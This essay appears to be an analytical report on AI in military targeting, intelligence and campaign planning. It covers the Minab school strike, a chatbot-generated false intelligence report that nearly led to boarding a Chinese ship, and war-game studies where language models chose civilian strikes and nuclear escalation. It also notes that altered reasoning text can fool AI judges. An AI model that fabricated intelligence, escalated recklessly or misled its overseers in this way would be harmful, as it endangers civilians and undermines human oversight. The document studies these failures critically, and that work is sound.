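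Radar missed the drone that killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, the second day of the Iran war. The soldiers had spent the morning in bunkers and took off their protective gear after a loudspeaker gave the all clear at about 9.38. Some 20 minutes later, the drone came through the roof of their command post, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). An AI that relied on the same radar would have had no better reason to keep them under cover. It might have done better with human reports. Soldiers told CBS News, for *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, that before the war they had seen American intelligence that put the site on an Iranian target list.

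Military records can also be out of date. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that some American targeting data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s (*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff began updating several thousand old targets there, and the critical ones took more than a year.

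The records also sit in separate systems. A Pentagon targeting document revised in April 2026 states that "no single interoperable solution has emerged" for the many systems that identify targets. Some of this is due to neglect, but armed forces also divide secret material on purpose, so that one spy or one stolen password exposes only part of it. To give an AI all the records, a government would have to connect what it had deliberately separated and accept the risk that a single breach could expose much more.

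### How fusion builds one picture

Data fusion combines reports from many sensors and sources into one picture of the situation. Systems differ in detail, but the work runs roughly like this:

1. *Align* the reports, by converting them to the same clock and the same coordinates.
2. *Match* them, by deciding which reports describe the same object.
3. *Combine* the matched reports into one estimate of position and movement.
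4. *Label* the object by type and by side: launcher or lorry, hostile or friendly.
5. *Share* the result with everyone who uses the picture.
6. *Update* the entry when new reports arrive, and delete it when it is too old to trust.

When it works, the combined estimate is better than any single report. Say that a satellite image locates the launcher with a typical error of 100 metres, and a drone with a typical error of 50 metres places it 100 metres further east. A standard method weights each report by one over the square of its error, so the drone counts four times as much as the satellite. The estimate lands 80 metres east of the satellite's position. If the two errors are independent, the typical error of the result is

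1 / √(1/100² + 1/50²) ≈ 45 metres

which is slightly better than the drone achieves alone. But the formula assumes that the matching was right. If two launchers stood 100 metres apart and each sensor saw a different one, the screen now shows a single launcher in a spot where neither is parked, with a smaller stated error than before.

A wrong label does more damage than a wrong position, because everyone who receives it acts on it. On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two Navy jets returning from strikes in Yemen for anti-ship missiles and fired at both. Task & Purpose, citing the Navy's investigation, reported that it destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the rest of the strike group first realised something was badly wrong when a legal officer noticed friendly symbols on an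 object previously labelled as an enemy missile. Then someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Until then, an AI that relied on the shared picture without questioning it would have had grounds to keep firing.

An outdated entry can remain in the data for years before it hurts anyone. On the first day of the Iran war, an American missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Investigators attributed the strike partly to flawed intelligence and old imagery, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon has not released their findings, so the details come from officials who spoke anonymously.

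The building had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images show it got its own entrance between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. In 2019 an American analyst noted changes at the site in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. The Los Angeles Times found that staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the database.

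The sharing step then passed on the old label. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to catch old or conflicting intelligence, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Maven could hardly have checked the label against a note that never reached the official record. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data, and nothing public suggests that its software malfunctioned. But Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays a CNN report that the targeting systems flagged some Iranian entries as outdated, and that senior commanders approved strikes on some of them anyway.

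### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

Even without stale records or broken links, a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time can be wrong about most of what it flags. The numbers here are invented. A province contains 10,000 objects that might be launchers, and 100 of them are. The detector flags 95 per cent of the real launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else:

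- real launchers flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- other objects flagged: 0.05 × 9,900 = 495
- share of flags that are right: 95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16 per cent

About five flags in six are false because the base rate, the share of real targets among all the objects searched, is low. Lorries outnumber launchers 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on lorries produces far more false flags than correct ones.

A commander therefore learns little from a detector's test accuracy until she knows where she will use it. The same detector, used at a missile base where 100 of the 200 objects are launchers, flags 95 launchers and 5 lorries, so 95 per cent of its flags are right.

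A second source helps a great deal if its errors are independent, meaning that a lorry the first source misidentifies as a launcher is no more likely than any other lorry to be misidentified by the second. Suppose an intercept system with the same error rates checks the 590 flagged objects, and the AI keeps only those that both sources flag. About 90 real launchers remain, along with only about 25 of the 495 false alarms. The share of flagged objects that are real launchers rises from 16 to 78 per cent, but five more launchers are missed.

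Calculating with odds gives the same result. Before any flag, the odds that an object is a launcher are 1 to 99. The first flag multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, giving 19 to 99. If the second flag comes from an independent source, it multiplies them by 19 again, giving 361 to 99.

Sources often share errors. Suppose 300 of the 495 false alarms are decoys or lorries carrying long pipes, and the second source is another camera that makes the same mistake about all 300. It still wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 195.

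| Check on the first detector | Real launchers kept | False alarms kept | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Independent second source | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Second source that shares 300 errors | 90 | 310 | 23% |
| Second source that copies the first | 95 | 495 | 16% |

The situation in the last row arises whenever two reports rely on the same database entry. If the later reviewers at Minab started from the site's military label, their reviews added little evidence that the label was correct, however many there were. An AI that counted each review as independent confirmation would have assigned a steadily higher probability to the school being a naval facility.

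### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report that AI had helped to produce circulated in the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen revealed the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

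According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret intercepts from government files and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn its conclusion into a standard intelligence report, a format officers are used to trusting, and sent it out. Nobody has said publicly whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

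According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the AI-generated report, learned how the analyst had produced it and found the mistake. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

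The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied any of this. An official told the news agency Europa Press the same day that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged plans and remains committed to "rigorous verification" of intelligence (Infobae, *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia tras artículo de plan militar*, 2026). Dozens of outlets carried the story, but they all repeat CNN, so they count as one source, as in the launcher example. CNN could not establish what the cargo really was either. The case is credible, and four people described it, but its details could still change.

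If CNN's account is right, the chatbot combined open and secret material into a single inference that may have looked like two sources agreeing. A hypothetical cargo of carbon fibre could be meant for aircraft parts or for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Almost all such shipments are innocent, so an entry on a manifest is weak evidence of a weapons programme. A chatbot that starts by assuming the cargo is for weapons can probably find intercepts that fit. Once the second use of AI had put the conclusion into the standard format, readers could not easily see how weak the evidence was.

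One of CNN's sources said such errors have not been isolated since these tools spread through the government. Several sources told CNN that younger analysts are more likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough, a form of automation bias, and more senior officials complained of pressure to publish faster, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. Officials also said the government has no single standard for checking what AI produces, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

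People reviewed the chatbot's output and changed the plan, though very late, so the chatbot did not direct the operation. An AI directing the operation would have had to find the error itself. A second model could check the first, but if it had similar training and read the same files, it might well make the same mistake.

### Would more sensors solve the problem?

More sensors would help wherever no existing sensor detected the threat. Another radar, or a better-placed one, might have detected the drone at Port Shuaiba. Coverage is also getting cheaper, and some of it isn't secret. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Chinese firm, Jing'an, claims to have used ship and flight data to locate more than 100 American warships and dozens of military aircraft within days in early 2026. The company is promoting itself, and American officials doubt that such firms can penetrate the stealth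 communications of US forces. But if even half of the claim is true, an AI could learn a good deal about a navy from data it can use without permission.

More coverage also means more objects to search. If the search in the launcher example widens from 10,000 objects to 100,000, and the new ground holds no more launchers, the detector still finds 95 launchers but now raises 4,995 false alarms, and fewer than 2 per cent of its flags are correct. The extra sensors help if they give a second, independent view of the same objects, but if they only enlarge the area, somebody has to check several thousand more flags.

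Images had shown a school at Minab for a decade, and the military already held the intelligence on the Chinese ship's manifest, so a shortage of sensors was not the problem in either case. At Minab, the official record did not reflect what had been correctly observed, and AI could be of real help in catching such mismatches. An automated check against public maps might have flagged the play area for a person to look at, and in June 2026 the Pentagon introduced an effort of this kind. Software could run such a check on every entry each night, whereas the North Korean update took people more than a year. Somebody would still have to resolve the conflicts it finds. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, described targeting as a moribund career field and said that as early as 2017 he could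 barely find people for the work.

No sensor can record some of what a commander needs to know. In November 2026 CNN reported American intelligence that Iran was developing options for a possible attack on senior officials in Washington. Officials familiar with the intelligence disagreed about whether Iran could carry out such an attack and whether it would try, and the White House said there was no credible threat to the country at the time, as IBTimes UK reported in *Marco Rubio Calls Some Intelligence Sources 'Liars and Criminals'* (2026). Better satellite images of a workshop or a shipment might settle whether Iran could attack, but they could not settle whether it would try, since governments prepare many options they never use and Iran's leaders may not have decided themselves.

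An intercepted order would be better evidence of intent than a photograph, but leaders change their minds and sometimes say things they want the other side to overhear. Their choices also depend on what the other side does next, so an AI directing a campaign would alter the intentions it was trying to measure.

Political resolve is even harder to measure, and it matters for judging the effects of earlier orders, the last item on the list at the start. Damage assessment can establish that a missile went through a roof, but no one could tell from Central Command's count of targets struck whether Iran's leaders were any closer to giving in.

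## Planning and judgement

Suppose an AI had a complete and accurate picture of western Iran, with the launcher beside the warehouse exactly where the map puts it. It would still have to decide what to do about the launcher, and that can involve three quite different tasks:

- *choosing targets*: whether to hit the launcher, with which weapon, and at what risk to anyone nearby;
- *planning a campaign*: in what order to attack launchers, airfields and ports over several weeks, and how many missiles to hold back in case the enemy does something unexpected;
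- *deciding what the war is for*: whether the aim is to stop missile fire, to force the other government to accept terms or to bring it down, and when to stop.

The aim of the war determines which campaign makes sense, and the campaign determines which targets are worth hitting. The launcher is an obvious target if the aim is to protect nearby cities from missiles, but hitting it tonight could be the worst option if the aim is a ceasefire that its commander is about to accept. An AI that is very good at picking targets but has the wrong aim will carry out the wrong campaign more quickly.

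There is less evidence about campaign planning than about target recognition or staff work. People can check whether an object really was a launcher, so there are measurements of how well software recognises targets, and the US Army's exercises with Maven gave a rough idea of how much staff work it saves. The public record on campaign planning consists mostly of contracts and announcements. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a prototype that the Pentagon commissioned in March 2025 from a team including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. The Pentagon wants it to draft operations plans and orders and to run war games on different courses of action. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. Its AI agents will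 continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. These announcements show that the Pentagon wants AI to help with planning, but they are not evidence that the plans are good.

The nearest thing to evidence on how an AI would choose a war's aims comes from experiments in which language models play or advise governments in imagined crises.

### Civilian targets

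Choosing a target requires judgement as well as recognition. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilian objects from military ones, and a commander also has to judge how much harm an attack may cause to bystanders. Drinkall tested three language models on this: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The models acted for states over many turns in 90 simulated crises, set in three regions, and chose what to attack.

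All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Drinkall also scored the strikes for civilian harm, using a measure he adapted from military doctrine. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test of only the early turns would have underestimated the harm.

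A headquarters could block some of these choices with a rule that rejects any proposal to strike a hospital. Such a rule is harder to write for a bridge or power station that soldiers and civilians share, because whether a strike is acceptable depends partly on how much it would help the campaign. Drinkall does not claim that his figures predict how a system adapted for military use would behave, and developers have since replaced all three models with newer ones. The gap between the models may matter more than any single figure. Llama chose nearly four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini, so a headquarters may unknowingly set its tolerance for civilian harm when it chooses a supplier.

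### Escalation in simulated crises

In January 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an experiment that later researchers have copied and criticised. Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe its design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. On each of 14 simulated days, eight "nation agents", all played by the same language model, chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiations to nuclear attack. A language model then described the consequences for the next day. Rivera's team tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2 in three starting scenarios (neutral, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each simulation ten times.

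All five models escalated early on, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. GPT-4-Base, the only model without further training on human ratings of its answers, escalated most. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear escalation was rare. These models are several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

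Elbaum and Panter reran the neutral scenario to see how easily an ordinary user could change the result. They picked Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to escalate readily. In some runs they lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. In others they added fewer than 50 words to the roughly 1,800-word instructions. Each action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, and the table gives the average score per nation over ten simulations.

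| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to think through ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Giving the model information about escalation made little difference, but asking it to write a de-escalation strategy before it acted cut the score by more than half. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

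Elbaum and Panter's result shows that a user can steer such a model with little effort. If 50 words can halve escalation, a different 50 words could probably increase it. The result does not show that the steered model had better judgement, because the score measures only escalation. A government that let an invader take its capital without resisting would score very well. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives.

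Ten runs are also too few to rule out rare disasters. The unmodified model took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per nation per simulation, which comes to about six across eight nations and ten simulations. With the de-escalation prompt, it took none. But suppose the true chance of a nuclear attack in any one simulation was still 25 per cent. Ten simulations in a row would then pass without one about 6 per cent of the time:

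0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056

Similar assurance that the chance of an attack was below 1 per cent would require about 300 simulations without an attack, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. The result would apply only to crises like the simulated one.

A score means more if we know what people would have done in the same position. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) reports a war game in which teams drawn from 214 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. In separate runs, language models simulated the teams' responses. People and models largely agreed at a high level but differed significantly in individual actions and strategic tendencies. When the models simulated discussions within a team, the simulated members kept up what the researchers call "a farcical harmony". This may be a more serious weakness than a tendency toward aggression, because a staff finds flaws in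 a plan partly through argument, and a simulated staff that always agrees gives the commander only one opinion.

The experts had nothing at stake either, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But it only measures how closely the models resemble experts, who are sometimes wrong. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites 2021 work by Emery, who found that computer-assisted war games can lead to more rational play and also to more nuclear use.

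### What the 95 per cent counts

The often-repeated figure that AI models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of war games comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne numbered the options for scoring but showed the models only the descriptions.

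The paper uses the figure of 95 per cent, or 20 of 21 games, for two different things. In one passage, it is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which begins with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. In another, it is the share of games that "saw tactical nuclear use", which Payne defines as any action at rung 450 or above.

The figure for tactical use would include a game even if its only move above the threshold was a threat. The threshold, rung 450, is a limited nuclear strike on a military target, but rungs 850 and 950 are threats to destroy cities.

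It also counts games rather than sides, so a game is included even if only one side crossed the line. Payne's rates for each model are 86 per cent for Claude, 79 per cent for Gemini and 64 per cent for GPT-5.2. Each model played a side 14 times, so together they crossed the line in 32 of 42 cases, or 76 per cent.

The share of individual decisions at rung 450 or above is much lower still. Payne counts 28 turns on which a model chose that level and the game continued. Even if both sides had also done so on the last turn of all 21 games, the total would be 70 out of 658 choices, or about one in ten. But in a real crisis, the share of games matters more, because even one nuclear strike would be a catastrophe.

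Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose lower rungs, 725 and 950. The game simulates accidents by occasionally raising a nuclear move by one to three rungs, and this raised both of its moves to the top rung.

The rules of the game probably account for much of the escalation. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. The scenarios added pressure too. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate". No model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal, even when it was losing. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the scoring may be enough to explain it, because a concession would have widened the gap and cost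 territory.

The rules cannot explain why the models behaved so differently under them. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed rung 450 only 17 per cent of the time and lost every game it played against the other models. With a deadline, it crossed that rung in every game and won 75 per cent of them. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the deadlines may not be the only cause. Still, a tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have judged GPT-5.2 too cautious.

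Payne's games also tested how well the models could predict an opponent's moves, which any planner has to do. Claude's forecasts fell within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 51 per cent for Gemini. Some of the errors came at decisive points. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as a sign that its resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

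### One model in three experiments

GPT-5.2 took part in two other studies from 2026, so it gives a rough idea of how much the design of an experiment matters.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a contest with a state that had no nuclear weapons. Launching a nuclear strike always won and carried no risk of retaliation. Touchent told the models that the state's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. Each model faced three versions of the situation in four languages, 30 times each.

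*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used less lopsided questions. International relations experts wrote its 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, using research on real crises. The escalation questions offered five options in random order: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, and using nuclear weapons. Eight models answered each of 9,514 versions of the questions five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

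| Experiment | What it counted | GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Games in which it chose rung 450 or above | 17% |
| Payne, with a deadline | Games in which it chose rung 450 or above | 100% |
| Touchent | Runs in which it advised a launch | 93–100%, depending on language and situation |
| Jensen and colleagues | Answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use | Between 8% and 23%, the range for all eight models |

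These measures differ, so averaging them would be misleading. Depending on the experiment, a headline could accurately say that GPT-5.2 almost always uses nuclear weapons or that it seldom does.

Changes unrelated to strategy can also affect a model's advice. In Touchent's version where the nuclear-armed state was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Touchent then kept the English description of the crisis but told the model which language to reason in. It advised a launch in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English had more than doubled the original rate, although the prompt was already in English.

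A model's answer can change even when the question does not. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. We should expect some disagreement from repeated sampling. If a model gave its favourite answer 85 per cent of the time on every question, all five answers would agree on 0.85⁵ ≈ 44 per cent of questions. But at least four would then agree on about 84 per cent. The actual figure was 67 per cent, so on about a third of questions no answer came up more than three times. The models must therefore be quite consistent on some questions and badly divided on others.

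The choices also depended on which country the models advised. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often for North Korea. That could reflect a prejudice from their training data or a reasonable view of what a weak state with few other options would do. Jensen and colleagues say their study design cannot distinguish between these explanations. In an earlier benchmark that Elbaum and Panter describe, models acted most aggressively as the United States or the United Kingdom.

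### Why war games prove little either way

These experiments are poor grounds for predicting that an AI adviser would start a nuclear war. The models had nothing at stake, and the designers chose the available options and the penalty for each. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game partly because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore measure what the models did once the game framing had got them to answer.

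Such games are equally poor grounds for confidence that a model would show restraint in a real crisis. A model may show restraint because the prompt asks for it or because the scenario puts it under no pressure, and neither condition may hold in a real crisis. A designer can test only the pressures she has thought of. GPT-5.2 behaved differently under Payne's deadlines than in his open-ended games, and other conditions that no one has tested may also change how a model behaves.

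The models are also hard to judge against history. No one has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so any nuclear use by a model looks reckless by comparison. But leaders in real crises feared for their own countries, and we don't know how they would have played Payne's game. Payne adds that the record may make these leaders look more restrained than they were, since we can observe only crises that ended without nuclear use, and luck may have helped.

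The deepest difficulty is that experimenters can measure how often a model escalates, how closely it resembles experts and how consistent it is, but not whether its advice was right. If Maven labels a lorry as a launcher, a better photograph can reveal the error. But if a president decides against a strike and the crisis ends peacefully, no one can rerun the crisis with the strike to see whether the restraint was wise.

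Consistency is still worth measuring. If an AI recommends a blockade in the morning and a withdrawal in the afternoon on the same facts, at least one recommendation was probably a mistake. A commander who asks only once will not know that the AI was nearly as likely to recommend the other option.

### How to test an AI planner

A war game tests a model's choices, but a campaign planner would be a larger system with a memory, access to databases and other AI agents working under it. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices, mostly from American, British and NATO sources, and identified eight underlying assumptions that are less reliable for such systems.

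One example is a planning system that works on a campaign over an extended period. It assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to separate agents, then combines their plans. Each plan may be sound by itself, but the strike plan may depend on a brigade being in the north on Tuesday while the supply plan has it arriving on Thursday. Testing the agents one at a time cannot reveal this conflict.

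The system also remembers its earlier work, so after six weeks it may behave differently from the system that passed the test, even though nobody has changed the software. And small variations accumulate, because each step builds on the one before. Suppose that each of 50 steps has a 98 per cent chance of going the same way as in the previous run. The chance that two runs match all the way through is only

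0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

Two headquarters that gave the system the same problem would then usually get different plans. That might be harmless if both plans were good, but the testers would need to know how much the plans varied before they could tell whether a software update had improved them.

Richard and colleagues argue that no one can yet support a broad claim that such a system is fit for command. They think testers could support narrower claims if the methods mature. Adequate testing would then have to:

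- define a limited role and the conditions in which the evidence applies;
- examine the steps that led to a plan, since a sensible-looking plan may rest on an invalid step;
- put fixed rules in separate software that checks consequential actions before they happen;
- repeat the same tasks often enough to measure how much the results vary;
- keep monitoring the system in service, set a date on which the old evidence expires, and make someone responsible for the uncertainty that remains.

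Checking every step by hand would be slow, so developers may want another AI to do it. But research that Richard and colleagues cite shows that altering an agent's written reasoning, without changing its actions, can raise an AI judge's false positive rate by up to 90 per cent. An enemy who could influence that text could make a bad plan look sound.

The review relies only on public documents and about a dozen interviews, and its team ran no tests of their own. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems.

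Lacey proposes that commanders write their intent before the war and then give no further orders. But Richard and colleagues point out that a planning system that has adapted properly to new intelligence can look identical from outside to one that has misread the commander's intent. If the system moved its effort from the coast to an inland airfield, for example, either explanation could be true. A commander could find out by asking the system, and then correct it, but Lacey expects the fighting to leave no time for that. The system would have to be tested beforehand in thousands of simulations, and the value of those tests would depend on how closely the simulations resembled the actual war.

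### Speed and success in Iran

Fast targeting did not bring a conclusive result in the Iran war. In August 2026, the defence scholar John Arquilla argued in Noema that speed and scale had not brought success. Feldstein's objection that the targeting systems do not address how to win appeared in Newsweek that November.

Speed might matter a great deal in one war and very little in another, depending on the aim. In a hypothetical war, an enemy has 300 launchers. Without AI, an air force destroys 10 a day and finishes in 30 days. With AI, it destroys 20 a day and finishes in 15. If the aim is to stop missile fire, the attacks on cities end 15 days sooner. If the aim is to make the enemy government give up power, and its leaders would rather lose every launcher than do that, they will refuse on day 15 just as they would have on day 30, even though the targeting system worked equally well.

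One reply to Feldstein and Arquilla is that people chose the aims in Iran. If those aims were unclear, or too ambitious for an air campaign, the planners would have been disappointed with or without Maven, and the war might have gone worse without it. Nobody knows how the war would have gone with the same aims and slower targeting, so the result is weak evidence about what the software contributed. It is even weaker evidence about whether an AI could make strategy, because officials used these systems only to find and rank targets.

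Feldstein could accept nearly all of that, because his objection would stand even if politicians were to blame for the outcome. The software might also have made their mistake easier to make, since leaders who see the number of targets struck rise every day may put off asking what the strikes are for. This is a conjecture about Washington in 2026, and confirming it would require records of what the leaders saw and discussed.

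Lacey could reply that the war in Iran was nothing like the machine-speed battles he has in mind. But winning such a battle would only show that an AI had excellent judgement about drones and missiles. Somebody would still have to decide what to demand from the loser, and neither the war games nor the war in Iran gives much reason to think an AI would make that decision well.

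## Human approval in rules and in practice

Even an AI with excellent judgement would have no legal power to order anyone to fire. In the United States, the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. Presidents have often gone to war without a declaration, and lawyers still argue about when they may. Orders go from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the head of a combatant command, such as Admiral Cooper, who delegates some of his authority to the officers below him.

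Delegated authority comes with limits. Cooper might, for example, let a wing commander approve strikes on mobile launchers when her staff expects no civilian deaths, and keep every other decision for himself. Rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may fire, contain many of these limits. The wing commander can have an analyst or Maven find the launchers, but she remains answerable for the strikes she approves and, unlike software, can be tried by court martial.

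An officer can delegate a great deal to a machine without treating it as a commander. If she approves attacks on any launcher in a certain valley before dawn, and a drone then picks out the launchers, her one decision covers the whole night. The main American rule on how much she may delegate is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Both kinds must be designed to let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

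Under the directive, a weapon may choose its own targets if a person exercises enough judgement beforehand, for example by deciding where to switch it on and for how long, though people often think someone must approve each attack. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the revised directive, like the original, leaves "appropriate levels" undefined. American diplomats have defended this at the United Nations by arguing that the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. A warship facing twenty incoming missiles does differ from a drone looking for one man in a crowded city, but an undefined standard is also hard to violate. The think tank CNAS (2023) called the phrase a centrepiece of the American position in the UN talks and thought changing it would have been very significant.

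The directive's other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must perform reliably under realistic conditions. The people who authorize or operate it must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement, according to a summary by the Pentagon, which now calls itself the U.S. Department of War.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the need is urgent. Defences that protect ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks do not need the review if a person supervises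 them. An official quoted by DoD ManTech called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change". Among other things, it clarified which weapons need this review.

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems", so it probably does not cover decision-support software such as Maven, which recommends targets but does not fire weapons. It does cover the missile that hits the launcher, but only as a weapon whose target a person selected. If that person approved forty files without opening them, the missile would still count as semi-autonomous, and no senior official would have to review the arrangement. A lawyer could argue that software integrated closely enough with a weapon is part of it, and that argument would be stronger if Maven ever sent orders to weapons with no person in between. The law of war applies to the strikes in any case.

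The directive also binds only the Pentagon. In *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to policing and border control. Because it is a departmental policy, the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

### Nuclear weapons and the Geneva talks

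Governments have made firmer promises about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. The United States, Britain and France made a joint commitment to human control that year. In the defence authorization act for 2025, Congress included a related principle, that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons should require positive human action. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

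The American promise of 2022 covers the information a president receives as well as the decision, whereas Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision. The difference could matter if a warning system reports that 200 missiles will land in 15 minutes. The president alone decides whether to retaliate, but if an AI has misread the sensors, its error has largely determined that decision. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a report of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. A president who saw only an AI's conclusion might have no grounds for the same doubt. None of these commitments provides for inspections, and it is hard to see how one government could verify what software another uses in its warning centres.

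No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers, have discussed them in Geneva since 2014. They told an expert group to draft elements of an agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The parties decide by consensus, so one objecting state can block a text. The UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 for a resolution calling for further consultations, but the resolution isn't binding. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover Maven, because its users can argue that people choose the targets.

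### Automation bias

All these rules depend on the person with final authority using it. Psychologists test this by giving people a task and an imperfect machine to help them. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which volunteers monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid and some without. The aid was usually right. When it failed to mention a problem, its users often missed problems that the unaided volunteers noticed. When it gave wrong advice, many users followed it even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

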